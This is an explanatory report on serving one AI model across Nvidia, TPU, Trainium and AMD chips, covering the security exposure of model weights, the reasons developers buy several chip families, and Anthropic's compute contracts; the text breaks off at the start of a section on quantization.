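# Serving one AI model on several chip families, and what it does to the security of the weights

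## How a model is served, and the four chip families

Serving a model, also called inference, means running it after training to answer users' requests. The trained model consists of weights, which are learned numbers, and large models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Developers serve models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, but large developers now run the same model on several designers' chips at once. Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it runs its model Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. A fourth designer, AMD, announced in July 2026 that Anthropic already used its MI355X GPUs and would deploy the newer MI450 series starting in the first half of 2027.

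A thief would want a model's weights because anyone with a copy and enough accelerators can run the model without paying the developer and without the developer's filters and monitoring. Each chip family has its own software and needs engineers who know it, so a developer that adds a family also adds to the software and staff it must trust to keep the weights secret.

### The path of one request

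Before a machine can answer requests, it has to load the model's weights from one or more weight-bearing files, meaning any stored files from which someone could recover the weights. When a group of machines starts up, the serving software fetches these files over the data centre's network, decrypts them if the operator stores them encrypted, splits the large tables of numbers into pieces and copies each piece into the memory of one accelerator. The pieces usually pass through the host, the server with an ordinary processor (CPU) that feeds the accelerators. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, on a new TPU system with AMD host processors, AMD describes the host's work as orchestration, data preparation and the fast link to the accelerators.

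Large models have to be split because they do not fit on one chip. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Google's TPU 8i, a chip for inference, has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, so the weights alone would nearly fill ten of these chips. At half a byte per weight, they would still need five. Real installations use more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that the startup Inferact ran Kimi K3 on 16 of Google's previous-generation TPUs and compared the result with a published set-up on 16 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Anthropic says only that it spreads its models over "tens of chips or more".

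Once the weights are in place, users can reach Claude through Anthropic's own interface or through a cloud platform, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Routing software then passes each request to a pool of servers. In 2025, Anthropic had separate pools for short and very long inputs, and a user's follow-up questions tended to go to the server that had handled the first. Anthropic says it aims for the same quality of answer from all its chips, so users need not know which ones handle their requests.

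A model generates a reply in two phases. First the accelerators process the whole prompt and store intermediate results to avoid repeating that work. Then they produce the reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. They calculate a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one from the likelier candidates, and the calculation repeats with that token added to the text. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* explains that speed in this phase depends on how fast the chip can read the needed weights from memory for each token.

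Chip designers are working hard on that step. In December 2026 Amazon presented the Trainium3SR, a chip that runs only the second phase and stores data in very fast on-chip memory. The complete weights go into that memory, according to 聯合新聞網's *AWS re:Invent 登場 Trainium4與3SR雙晶片+代理式資安受矚目*. By Amazon's own measurements, its 1.1-trillion-weight model, Ergo, produces over 400 tokens a second on ordinary Trainium3 chips and up to 2,200 with the new chips added. The service is still a limited preview, but it shows the commercial pressure to keep the weights permanently loaded and as close as possible to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

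### Why every serving fleet holds usable weights

Encryption works well for weights in storage or in transit across a network. But to produce a token, the accelerator has to multiply numbers derived from the user's text by the weights, and multiplying by encrypted weights would yield noise. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size at hundreds of tokens a second. In ordinary serving, the weights therefore sit in the accelerators' memory in usable form for as long as the machines are in service.

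Many large models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a portion of their weights for any one token. This makes them cheaper to run but barely changes how exposed the weights are, because the next token may need a different portion, so all the weights have to stay loaded.

Confidential computing is a form of hardware protection meant to keep data in use unreadable even to the machine's operator. It reduces the number of people who could read the weights, but the chip still needs them in usable form. In the TPU system that TechRadar describes, AMD promises encryption in the host's memory and in transit. While the TPU is running, AMD promises hardware isolation, which protects the weights in place of encryption.

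A thief who breaks into one machine often gets only a slice of the model, since the rest is on neighbouring machines. This is an obstacle, but a limited one, because the group of machines as a whole holds a complete copy, and the software that starts the group must be able to reach the complete file. One group can also serve only so many users, so a developer with millions of users runs many groups in parallel, each with its own copy. A fleet, here the machines of one chip family at one operator, therefore has several places from which someone could take the weights: the storage, the hosts during loading, the accelerators' memory during service, and the accounts that control all three. A thief who succeeds in one fleet doesn't need to attack the others, because they hold the same model.

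### The four chip families

A chip family is a line of accelerators from one designer that share a toolchain, meaning the compilers, libraries, debuggers and profilers engineers use to get a model running on them. Four families matter for large models outside China.

| Chip family | Designer | Current generation in late 2026 | Main programming route | How a developer gets the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
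| Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia | Vera Rubin, with Blackwell Ultra still on sale | CUDA | Sold; many clouds also rent them out |
| TPUs | Google | Seventh (Ironwood) in use; eighth (8t, 8i) announced in April 2026 | JAX and XLA | Both: mostly rented through Google Cloud, some sold since the second quarter of 2026 |
| Trainium | Amazon | Trainium3 | Neuron SDK | Rented only, through Amazon's cloud; direct sales planned from late 2027 |
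| AMD Instinct GPUs | AMD | MI450 series, including the MI455X | ROCm | Sold, to cloud providers among others |

The four chip families are programmed with different kinds of software. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and ROCm is AMD's counterpart. JAX is a Google framework in which engineers write a model's calculations, and XLA is the compiler that turns them into instructions for a TPU. Amazon's Neuron SDK bundles the compiler and tools for Trainium. Most AI engineers write in PyTorch, a framework that came out of Meta, and in autumn 2026 Google and Amazon each presented software that lets PyTorch programs run on their chips mostly without rewriting. Tom's Hardware interprets both moves as attempts to weaken Nvidia's dominance in software. The PyTorch code can now look similar across chip families, but each family still needs its own compiled programs, the machine code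 that its toolchain produces.

The last column of the table is changing quickly. Nvidia has always sold widely. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its sales were $60.1 billion to the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). AMD sells complete racks under the name Helios, and server makers such as HPE now ship them too, according to a December release from AMD and HPE.

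Google long kept its TPUs for itself and Google Cloud customers. It delivered the first ones to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, which does not name the customers. Most TPUs still stay with Google, which uses them itself or rents them out. In 2027, Oracle's cloud will become the first large cloud other than Google's to offer TPUs, according to TechRadar's *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*. Meta already serves models on TPUs, but it is unclear whose data centres they are in.

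Amazon is further behind in selling its chips to outside customers. The Indian Express' *Amazon explores selling Trainium AI chips* noted in June 2026 that the company had historically turned down requests to buy them. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has since told investors that it intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud in late 2027. As Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026) points out, this is a statement of intent, and Amazon has published neither prices nor a way to order.

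Whether a chip's designer sells it or only rents it out matters for the security of the weights. If the chip is only available for rent from its designer, choosing the chip also means choosing the operator, the company that runs the machines. A developer that wants Trainium today has to put its weights on machines that Amazon runs. Once the designer sells the chips, the developer can choose the operator separately, either placing the chips with another cloud or running them itself.

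### The layers of a weight-serving stack

The weight-serving stack is everything that handles the weights on one kind of deployment, from the chips to the people. One supplier can supply much of it. By AMD's description, the racks that Anthropic will use have GPUs, host CPUs, networking and ROCm software that all come from AMD.

The accelerator is the bottom layer, and its memory holds the weights while the model is being served. Firmware, the low-level code on the chip and the boards around it, starts the hardware and keeps running beneath the operating system. A firmware flaw can be serious because the software above may be unable to detect it.

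The host machine comes next, with its CPU, operating system, network cards and, in a cloud, usually a layer of software or special hardware that separates customers from each other. Programs reach the accelerator through the driver, which is part of the operating system. Above the driver, the runtime reserves memory on the accelerator, places the weights there and starts the compiled programs. Those programs consist largely of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.

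Serving software, such as the widely used open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, accepts requests, bundles them to keep the chips busy, and keeps track of the intermediate results for each conversation. It also loads the weights and distributes them over the chips. It relies on the storage that holds the weight files, the system that hands out decryption keys, and the control software that starts new groups of machines when demand rises. An attacker who takes over the control software might not need to break into any accelerator.

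The last layer is the staff. The operator's technicians maintain the machines, the developer's engineers write and tune the serving software, and the chip designer's engineers often help. iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic assigned dozens of developers in 2025 to get more than a million Trainium chips working, with help from Amazon's staff. The number of people who could have read the weights is not public. Some of this work can be done with dummy weights, and a careful developer would require them wherever possible.

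One chip family can have more than one stack. Google's TPU 8tx, a system it is offering for confidential inference, uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, but Tom's Hardware lists a different host CPU (AMD's instead of Google's own) and a different network between the chips.

### One secret, several stacks

A developer that runs one model on all four chip families has at least four stacks, and each must protect the same weights. The weakest stack may determine whether the weights are stolen. But the stacks may share the developer's accounts, storage and engineers, and the type of chip doesn't matter to a thief who gets in through those. How much risk an extra stack adds depends on how the theft would happen, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the extra chips save.

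A developer can add clouds without adding chip families, so counting families alone would give a misleading answer. Many companies rent out Nvidia GPUs, and a developer that goes from using one of them to using three adds two operators, with their buildings, host machines and staff, but keeps the same toolchain. From 2027, a developer that already uses TPUs at Google will be able to add an operator in a similar way by renting TPUs from Oracle.

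One operator can also offer several chip families. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes Amazon's cloud chief Matt Garman as claiming that Amazon has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add two million more over two years. The same cloud rents out Trainium, so a developer there can add a second chip family without bringing in a new operator. Amazon also uses its own networking technology, Elastic Fabric Adapter, for both kinds of chip.

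Suppose a developer runs its model on Nvidia GPUs in two clouds and on Trainium in one of them. It then relies on two chip families, two operators and three stacks. Giving up Trainium removes one toolchain, but the developer still has to trust both operators. If it instead leaves the cloud that has only Nvidia GPUs, it has one fewer operator to trust but still needs both toolchains.

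## Why developers buy several chip families

Each extra chip family takes engineering time and gives the developer more machines to defend, so developers need a good reason to add one. Developers and analysts usually cite supply, price and bargaining power, often together, but these reasons lead to quite different fleets. A developer that is short of chips has to run a lot of traffic on the second family, while one that only wants a better price from its main supplier may need just enough of those chips to make a threat to switch believable.

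Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which filed the prospectus (Form S-1) for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq in November. Companies are liable for false statements in a prospectus, so it deserves more trust than a press release, but it is also meant to sell shares. According to Mint, the analyst Patrick Moorhead thinks that Anthropic's mix of chips is not new but that the company now pitches it to investors as a core advantage.

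### Supply

One argument for buying several chip families is that no single designer can deliver enough chips soon enough. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Its computing capacity did not keep up, and when it announced a larger agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it admitted that the growth had hurt reliability and performance for many users, especially at peak hours. It later told investors that future demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and be "limited principally by the availability of compute", a phrase that CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes from a confidential draft of the prospectus.

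A company raising money for data centres has an interest in saying this, but its spending is harder to dismiss. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that demand exceeded Anthropic's contracted capacity in the third quarter, and that the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which Anthropic says costs much more than computing under long contracts. Its compute for the entire second quarter had cost $5.6 billion.

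A developer that can use four chip families can take whichever chips arrive first. Anthropic says in the filing, as quoted by Mint, that it manages its capacity "as a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners". Software sends each workload to the chips that run it most productively. Forlini (2026) adds in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years building this software, which it calls its "proprietary orchestration layer".

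Some of the pooling happens within a single chip family. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic used a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, most of them to serve users. In the evening the company switched some of the chips to training, and it paused those training runs during the day when users came back.

"Fungible", meaning interchangeable, is a slight overstatement. Moorhead points out that moving between chip families remains difficult, more so for training than for serving. A model can use the whole pool only after engineers have made it run on every chip family in the pool.

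#### What Anthropic has ordered

Companies usually measure these agreements by the electricity the machines can draw. Amazon's million Trainium2 chips needed roughly one gigawatt (GW). Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud* cites industry estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips.

The table below shows Anthropic's main agreements. Infobae gives all the sums except AMD's, which comes from CNA. Amazon's figures for power and number of chips come from Anthropic's announcement, and AMD's come from AMD. The other power and chip figures come from Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* (Broadcom), Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*, The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan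 Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO* (SpaceX) and CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*.

| Chip family | Supplier | Operator | Size | Spending | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs | Google | Google | Up to a million chips and over 1 GW by the end of 2026 | At least $121.3 billion | Chips announced October 2025; spending from April 2026 to July 2033 |
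| TPUs | Broadcom, which develops them with Google | Outside partners, in centres set up for Anthropic | 3.5 GW | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Announced April 2026; capacity from 2027 |
| Trainium | Amazon | Amazon | Up to 5 GW | $110 billion | Announced April 2026; runs to April 2036 |
| Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft | Microsoft | Up to 1 GW at first | At least $44.9 billion | Announced November 2025; spending from November 2026 |
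| Nvidia GPUs | SpaceX | SpaceX | At least 325,000 chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Signed May to October 2026; runs through 2029 |
| Nvidia GPUs | Nscale | Nscale | About 460 megawatts | $44.6 billion | Reported August 2026; runs to 2033 |
| Nvidia GPUs | Lambda | Lambda | Not public | $41.3 billion | Runs to 2034 |
| AMD GPUs | AMD | AMD names none | Up to 2 GW | Over $20 billion | Announced July 2026; first gigawatt from the first half of 2027 |

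The sizes in the table are less certain than they look. For example, the table lists 3.5 GW for the TPUs from Google and Broadcom, but Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 GW.

If each contract counts towards its main chip family, TPUs account for about $282 billion of this spending, Nvidia GPUs for $251 billion, Trainium for $110 billion and AMD for a little over $20 billion. These sums mix minimums with maximums and cover different periods, but they indicate that the company relies heavily on two families, uses a third on a large scale and is only starting with the fourth.

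Anthropic also gets its Nvidia GPUs from four operators, but all four have to buy from Nvidia, so adding more clouds with Nvidia GPUs could not make Anthropic less vulnerable to fluctuations in Nvidia's supply. Ashish Nadkarni of the research firm IDC told Business Insider, in remarks that Mint reprints, that a mix of chip families does reduce that vulnerability.

Anthropic now spreads its orders across chip families, but this may not last. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's fleet will peak in 2027 and that chips from Broadcom will make up over 70% of the fleet by the end of the decade. If this is right, Anthropic will again depend on one family, though a different one than before.

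#### Why the totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's computing commitments between $518 billion and $900.9 billion. The lowest figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September, which covered six partners. Anthropic left the total blank in the version made public in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, and news organisations calculated their own totals.

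Forlini, writing for Fortune, reached a total of $542 billion to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of signed commitments to between $125 billion and $150 billion of further capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. She describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but most of the dates in the table fall in 2026, so the figure is more likely the total of many agreements. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put TPU and GPU contracts at about $800 billion. MarketWatch reached a similar figure, $807 billion, by including potential spending as well as firm commitments. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* counted only contracts with a named partner and got $637 billion.

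Anthropic then filled in the total it had left blank, giving $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the version of 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Both totals leave out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. However, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and permits. Excluding that part leaves about $682 billion.

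The sum due in the near future is a better guide than any of these totals to whether Anthropic will have enough chips soon. Observer puts that sum at $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027, about three times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the second quarter of 2026.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI is diversifying too. It agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD GPUs over several chip generations (OpenAI, 2025), three times the maximum Anthropic has agreed to take from AMD. OpenAI and AMD first worked together on the older MI300X. AMD said the first systems with the new chips would come online in the second half of 2026 through several deployment partners, and that deployment would speed up during 2027.

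Mint adds that OpenAI planned to start using its own chips in 2026 and that, according to one unnamed Bloomberg source, it intends to buy Google's chips. The final terms of any purchase are not known. Having its own chip would make OpenAI less dependent on other designers' decisions, but would also add another chip family and toolchain.

#### The same factories

All four families depend on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the most advanced chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The fast memory next to the processors comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In the prospectus, Anthropic lists its dependence on TSMC and Taiwan as a risk. The dangers it cites include natural disasters, tensions with China, power grid failures and trade restrictions, according to NDTV Profit. In the cautionary statement to *AAI 2026* (2026), a summary of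 that year's product launches, AMD also lists its reliance on outside manufacturers and the availability of memory as risks.

How much this weakens the argument depends on what goes wrong. Suppose an earthquake cuts TSMC's output by 30% for every customer. A developer that gets a quarter of its new chips from each of four families loses 30% of its deliveries, the same as one that buys only from Nvidia. If instead one designer finds a fault in a new chip and delivers six months late, the diversified developer waits for only a quarter of its order.

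Ordinary scarcity falls somewhere between the two. Buying from a second designer does not increase what TSMC and the memory makers can produce. But each designer reserves its own share of that production and decides which customers get the chips. A developer that can use four families can therefore order from four designers and get more chips, which leaves fewer for developers that can use only one.

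A signed agreement also doesn't guarantee chips. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* reports that Nscale had about 50,000 accelerators running out of a planned 461,000 and had not yet secured the financing for Anthropic's machines. If Nscale fails to deliver on time, Anthropic may be able to leave without paying, but it would still lack the chips. The supply argument is still the best supported of the three, because Anthropic did run short and paid extra for what it could get.

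### Price

Developers compare chips by cost per token, which is the hourly cost of the chip divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. A chip that costs less per hour may still cost more per token, because it may also produce fewer tokens.

Hourly chip costs are mostly secret, but SpaceX disclosed the price of one deal in its listing documents. According to The Next Web, SpaceX supplies Anthropic with 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month, which is about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.27 per hour. In the following comparison, chip A has this hourly price, and all the other numbers are invented.

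| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $5.27 | $3.50 |
| Tokens per second | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Tokens per hour | 7.2 million | 5.4 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.73 | $0.65 |

Chip B is a quarter slower than chip A but still about 11% cheaper per token. It loses that advantage if its speed falls below about 1,330 tokens per second. If the engineers get only 1,200 out of it, because its software is less mature or they know it less well, a million tokens cost $0.81 and chip A is cheaper. Idle time has the same effect. Chip B also costs $0.81 per million tokens if it runs at full speed but sits unused for a fifth of its hours.

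A chip also has no single speed to put into the formula. An accelerator that serves many users at once produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next token. The same chip can therefore be cheaper than another for processing documents overnight but more expensive for live conversation.

Buying several chip families can save money because different work suits different chips. Suppose a developer has equal amounts of two kinds of work. The first kind costs $0.60 per million tokens on chip A and $0.80 on chip B. The second costs $0.70 on A and $0.55 on B. Doing everything on A costs $0.65 on average, and doing everything on B costs $0.675. Sending each kind of work to the chip that does it more cheaply lowers the average to $0.575, about 12% less than using A alone.

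Anthropic (2026) claims this benefit when it says it can match workloads to the chips best suited for them, but it gives no figure for the saving. Mediafax cites an unnamed person familiar with the company's strategy as saying that a dollar buys more computing this way than with a single supplier.

#### What the vendors claim

The chip designers do publish figures. AMD promises "up to 30% more" tokens per dollar from its Helios racks than from the leading competing system. A full 30% gain would lower the cost per token by 23%, since each dollar would buy 1.3 times as many tokens.

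AMD explains in a footnote how it got the number. Its laboratory estimated the output of a Helios rack and of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack running one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. It combined the estimates for several response speeds and divided by projected hourly prices. Both the throughput and the prices are therefore estimates from a company that sells one of the racks. Another developer's model may perform differently, and a large customer will have negotiated its own prices.

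In the same release, AMD makes a far larger claim, that its MI350P card delivers up to 4.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar as the competition. AMD did run tests for this claim, but it compared the card with Nvidia's H200, which is two generations older than Vera Rubin, and published the highest ratio it found at any number of simultaneous requests. The price of the AMD server is again AMD's own estimate.

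Amazon and Google are vaguer. Amazon's Andy Jassy said its chips offer "high performance at significantly lower cost", but gave no figure. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said Anthropic decided to use many more TPUs because of the price and performance its teams had seen over several years. Both men were promoting their own products. Still, a repeat order of this size from a well-informed customer is some evidence for Kurian's claim. A buyer would learn more from independent tests that ran the same large model on all four families, with equally well-tuned software, and compared them at the prices customers actually pay.

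The agreements themselves are a poor way to compare chip prices. 22V Research puts the going rate for Nvidia's Vera Rubin at about $16 million per megawatt per year, and the Nscale contract, at $44.6 billion over six years for 460 megawatts, works out to about that much. The same calculation for the Amazon agreement, which is for more than $100 billion over ten years and up to 5 GW, gives only $2 million. The real difference between Trainium and Nvidia prices is surely less than eightfold, because the $100 billion is a minimum, the 5 GW is a maximum, and the machines will arrive over several years.

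#### How long a price advantage lasts

Even a real saving may not last as long as the contract. AMD plans new generations of accelerators in 2027 and 2028, and its competitors release chips at a similar pace. A lead of 10% or 20% can disappear with the next release, while Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon run for seven and ten years. The Amazon agreement partly allows for this, because it covers the chips from Trainium2 to Trainium4 and gives Anthropic the option to buy later ones.

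When a long contract obliges a developer to pay for chips whether or not it uses them, leaving them idle saves nothing. The developer should therefore use all of them, even those with a high nominal cost per token. Comparing the cost of chip families matters most before signing, when the developer knows least about how well its model will run on the new chips.

The developer has to weigh any saving against the cost of making the model run well on the extra chips and protecting it there. For a very large buyer, a saving of a few per cent can still be a lot of money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, although according to Downing less than a third of its compute spending went to serving customers.

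### Bargaining power

A developer can also gain from a second chip family without moving much work to it, if its main supplier believes the developer could move that work. Here is an invented example.

Suppose a developer buys a billion chip-hours a year from one supplier at $5 each. Each hour costs the supplier $3 to provide, so the supplier makes $2 billion a year in profit. A rival's chips could do 30% of the work for the equivalent of $4.60 an hour. Moving this share would save the developer 40 cents on each of 300 million hours, or $120 million a year. The supplier would lose $2 of profit on each of those hours, or $600 million a year.

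The supplier would rather cut its price on all billion hours by up to 60 cents than lose the 30%. The developer's average cost after moving would be $4.88, so it would stay for any price below that. The two can agree on any price between $4.40 and $4.88. If they settle on the midpoint, $4.64, the developer keeps all its work with the supplier and saves $360 million, three times what it would have saved by moving.

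Moorhead, the analyst, makes the same point about Nvidia. In his view, a buyer bargains from a much stronger position if it can move its work between four kinds of chip, and he thinks this puts Nvidia's pricing power at risk. Brad Gastwirth, who heads research and market intelligence at Circular Technology, disagrees about the near term. He thinks a wider choice of chips does not remove Nvidia's advantages in performance, networking and software. In the earlier example, the rival chip might really cost $5.20 for the same work once its weaknesses are included, and the customer's threat to switch would then not be credible. None of the analysts Mint quotes points to a price cut that Anthropic has won.

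#### When chips are scarce

The example assumes that the supplier could not resell the 300 million hours, which does not fit the market of 2026. If other customers are waiting and will pay $5, the supplier loses nothing when the developer leaves and has no reason to offer a discount. If it could resell the hours at $4.50, it would lose 50 cents on each, or $150 million. It would then cut its price by at most 15 cents, and the two sides would be negotiating between $4.85 and $4.88.

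The supply and bargaining reasons for buying a second chip family are therefore strongest at different times. The scarcer chips are, the more a developer needs a second family, but the less bargaining power it has with its first supplier. Anthropic had no such power when it paid well above the long-term rate for short-term computing. That could change if there is a glut. Ken Griffin, head of the investment firm Citadel, has warned that too much computing capacity would send rental prices into "freefall". But even customers with a single chip family would then get lower prices.

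The threat should also work better against suppliers whose chips are hard to place elsewhere, because they have more to lose when a large customer leaves. Many companies can use an Nvidia GPU that Anthropic gives up. Google's TPUs have fewer users, so an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers them harder to lease to someone else, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

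Small developers have less to gain from using several chip families. Moorhead believes that only the biggest AI companies have the resources to switch between them, and Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson says the effort and investment may not be worthwhile for smaller companies. The developer in the example spent $5 billion and saved about 7%. At the same rate, a firm that spends $10 million a year would save $720,000, enough to pay for a few engineers at most. Such a firm would probably save a smaller percentage, because no supplier fears losing its business.

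#### Contracts that cannot be cancelled

Anthropic has already given up much of its freedom to leave its suppliers. In the draft that Reuters saw, about 80% of the $518 billion was in commitments that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for regardless of use. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay the difference, and the Amazon agreement has similar terms. It can leave Microsoft only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Neither side can end the Broadcom leases unless there is a default.

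The exception is Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, which Infobae reports can end on 90 days' notice from March 2027. Anthropic could therefore credibly threaten to leave one of its largest agreements for Nvidia GPUs.

A second chip family gives a developer the most bargaining power before it signs a long contract. After that, the developer can bargain only over orders it has not yet placed. Those orders are large for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. But Anthropic's agreement with Google runs until 2033 and its agreement with Amazon until 2036, and any discount it failed to get in 2026 will be hard to recover before they end.

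#### Suppliers that own shares in their customers

Most of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it, whereas the bargaining example assumes that buyer and seller are connected only by the price. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Alongside the listing, Anthropic privately sold another $26 billion of stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Nvidia bought $10 billion of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

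These shares give the suppliers little direct say in Anthropic's decisions, because its business partners mostly hold non-voting stock, according to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Owning shares also gives a supplier little reason to charge Anthropic less. Most estimates put Google's stake at a little more than a tenth of the company at the listing price, though it may have been somewhat less. If Google charges Anthropic an extra dollar, it therefore loses roughly ten cents as a shareholder and keeps the other ninety.

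Money that depends on using a particular supplier's chips matters more. The clearest case is OpenAI's agreement with AMD, which gave OpenAI a warrant (a right to acquire shares on terms fixed in advance) for up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns the first part when it deploys the first gigawatt of AMD chips, and further parts as its purchases grow to 6 GW. AMD's share price also has to reach certain targets, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones. The full 160 million shares are worth $16 billion for every $100 of AMD's share price.

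In effect this is a discount that grows with each order. It suggests that large developers have bargaining power, since AMD was willing to offer a stake in itself to win one as a customer. Yet once the agreement is in force, it discourages diversification, because if OpenAI stops at 2 GW and switches to another designer's chips, it gives up the shares it would have earned by buying the remaining 4 GW.

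By contrast, AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in exchange for shares, and Anthropic expects to get more than $20 billion worth of computing capacity from AMD. The investment could cover up to a quarter of the price of that capacity, but it makes the chips cheaper only if AMD pays more for the shares than they are worth. According to UA.News, AMD and Google both make part of their funding conditional on their equipment being leased or going into operation.

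Broadcom is the supplier most closely tied to Anthropic. It has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. The interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the loan can be converted into Anthropic shares at 85% of the market price. Anthropic warns of "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect its access to computing power.

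Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, sees Broadcom as following Nvidia, which has used its strong finances for years to boost chip sales. This may partly explain why price cuts are so hard to find. A supplier that lowers its price for one customer has to expect others to ask for the same, but it can lend to a customer or invest in it without changing its prices. Developers may have benefited from bargaining through such loans and investments, which would also have given them new obligations to their suppliers.

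#### Suppliers that sell rival models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer their own AI models. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about its business that help them compete with it. They may already be putting their own needs first. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports, based on a leaked filing, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from the three because they increasingly saw it as a competitor.

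A supplier that competes with Anthropic may refuse a deal that an ordinary supplier would accept, because it also gains when Anthropic runs short of chips. Although this makes a threat to leave less effective, Anthropic has more reason to keep that option, because if it served its models only on TPUs at Google, it would depend on a direct competitor for every answer they give.

Anthropic is responding by relying less on the large clouds. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases computing equipment for dedicated data centres, while outside partners provide the buildings and power and manage the sites. The TPU lease connected with Broadcom is part of this change. It will reduce Google's role as an operator, but the chips will still use Google's design and toolchain.

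A second chip family helps a developer negotiate with its main supplier only if the model already runs on those chips, or nearly does. A supplier that knows its customer would need a year to move has little reason to offer better terms. The developer therefore has to keep the model working on the second chip family even if it sends only 5% of its traffic there, and the machines that serve this 5% hold the complete weights.

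## The files and software each chip family adds

To serve the model on any chip family, engineers start from the same master checkpoint, the files that hold the trained weights. They convert these weights and build programs for each kind of chip. Some of these steps leave another complete copy of the weights on disk. Others produce only a program, which is of little use to a thief without the weights. The developer can often choose which of these a step produces.

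### From the master checkpoint to a running service

#### Choosing a number format

Checkpoints commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. For serving, developers often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits so the chip can read them from memory faster. They have to repeat this step, called quantization, for any chip that uses a different 8-bit or 4-bit format.

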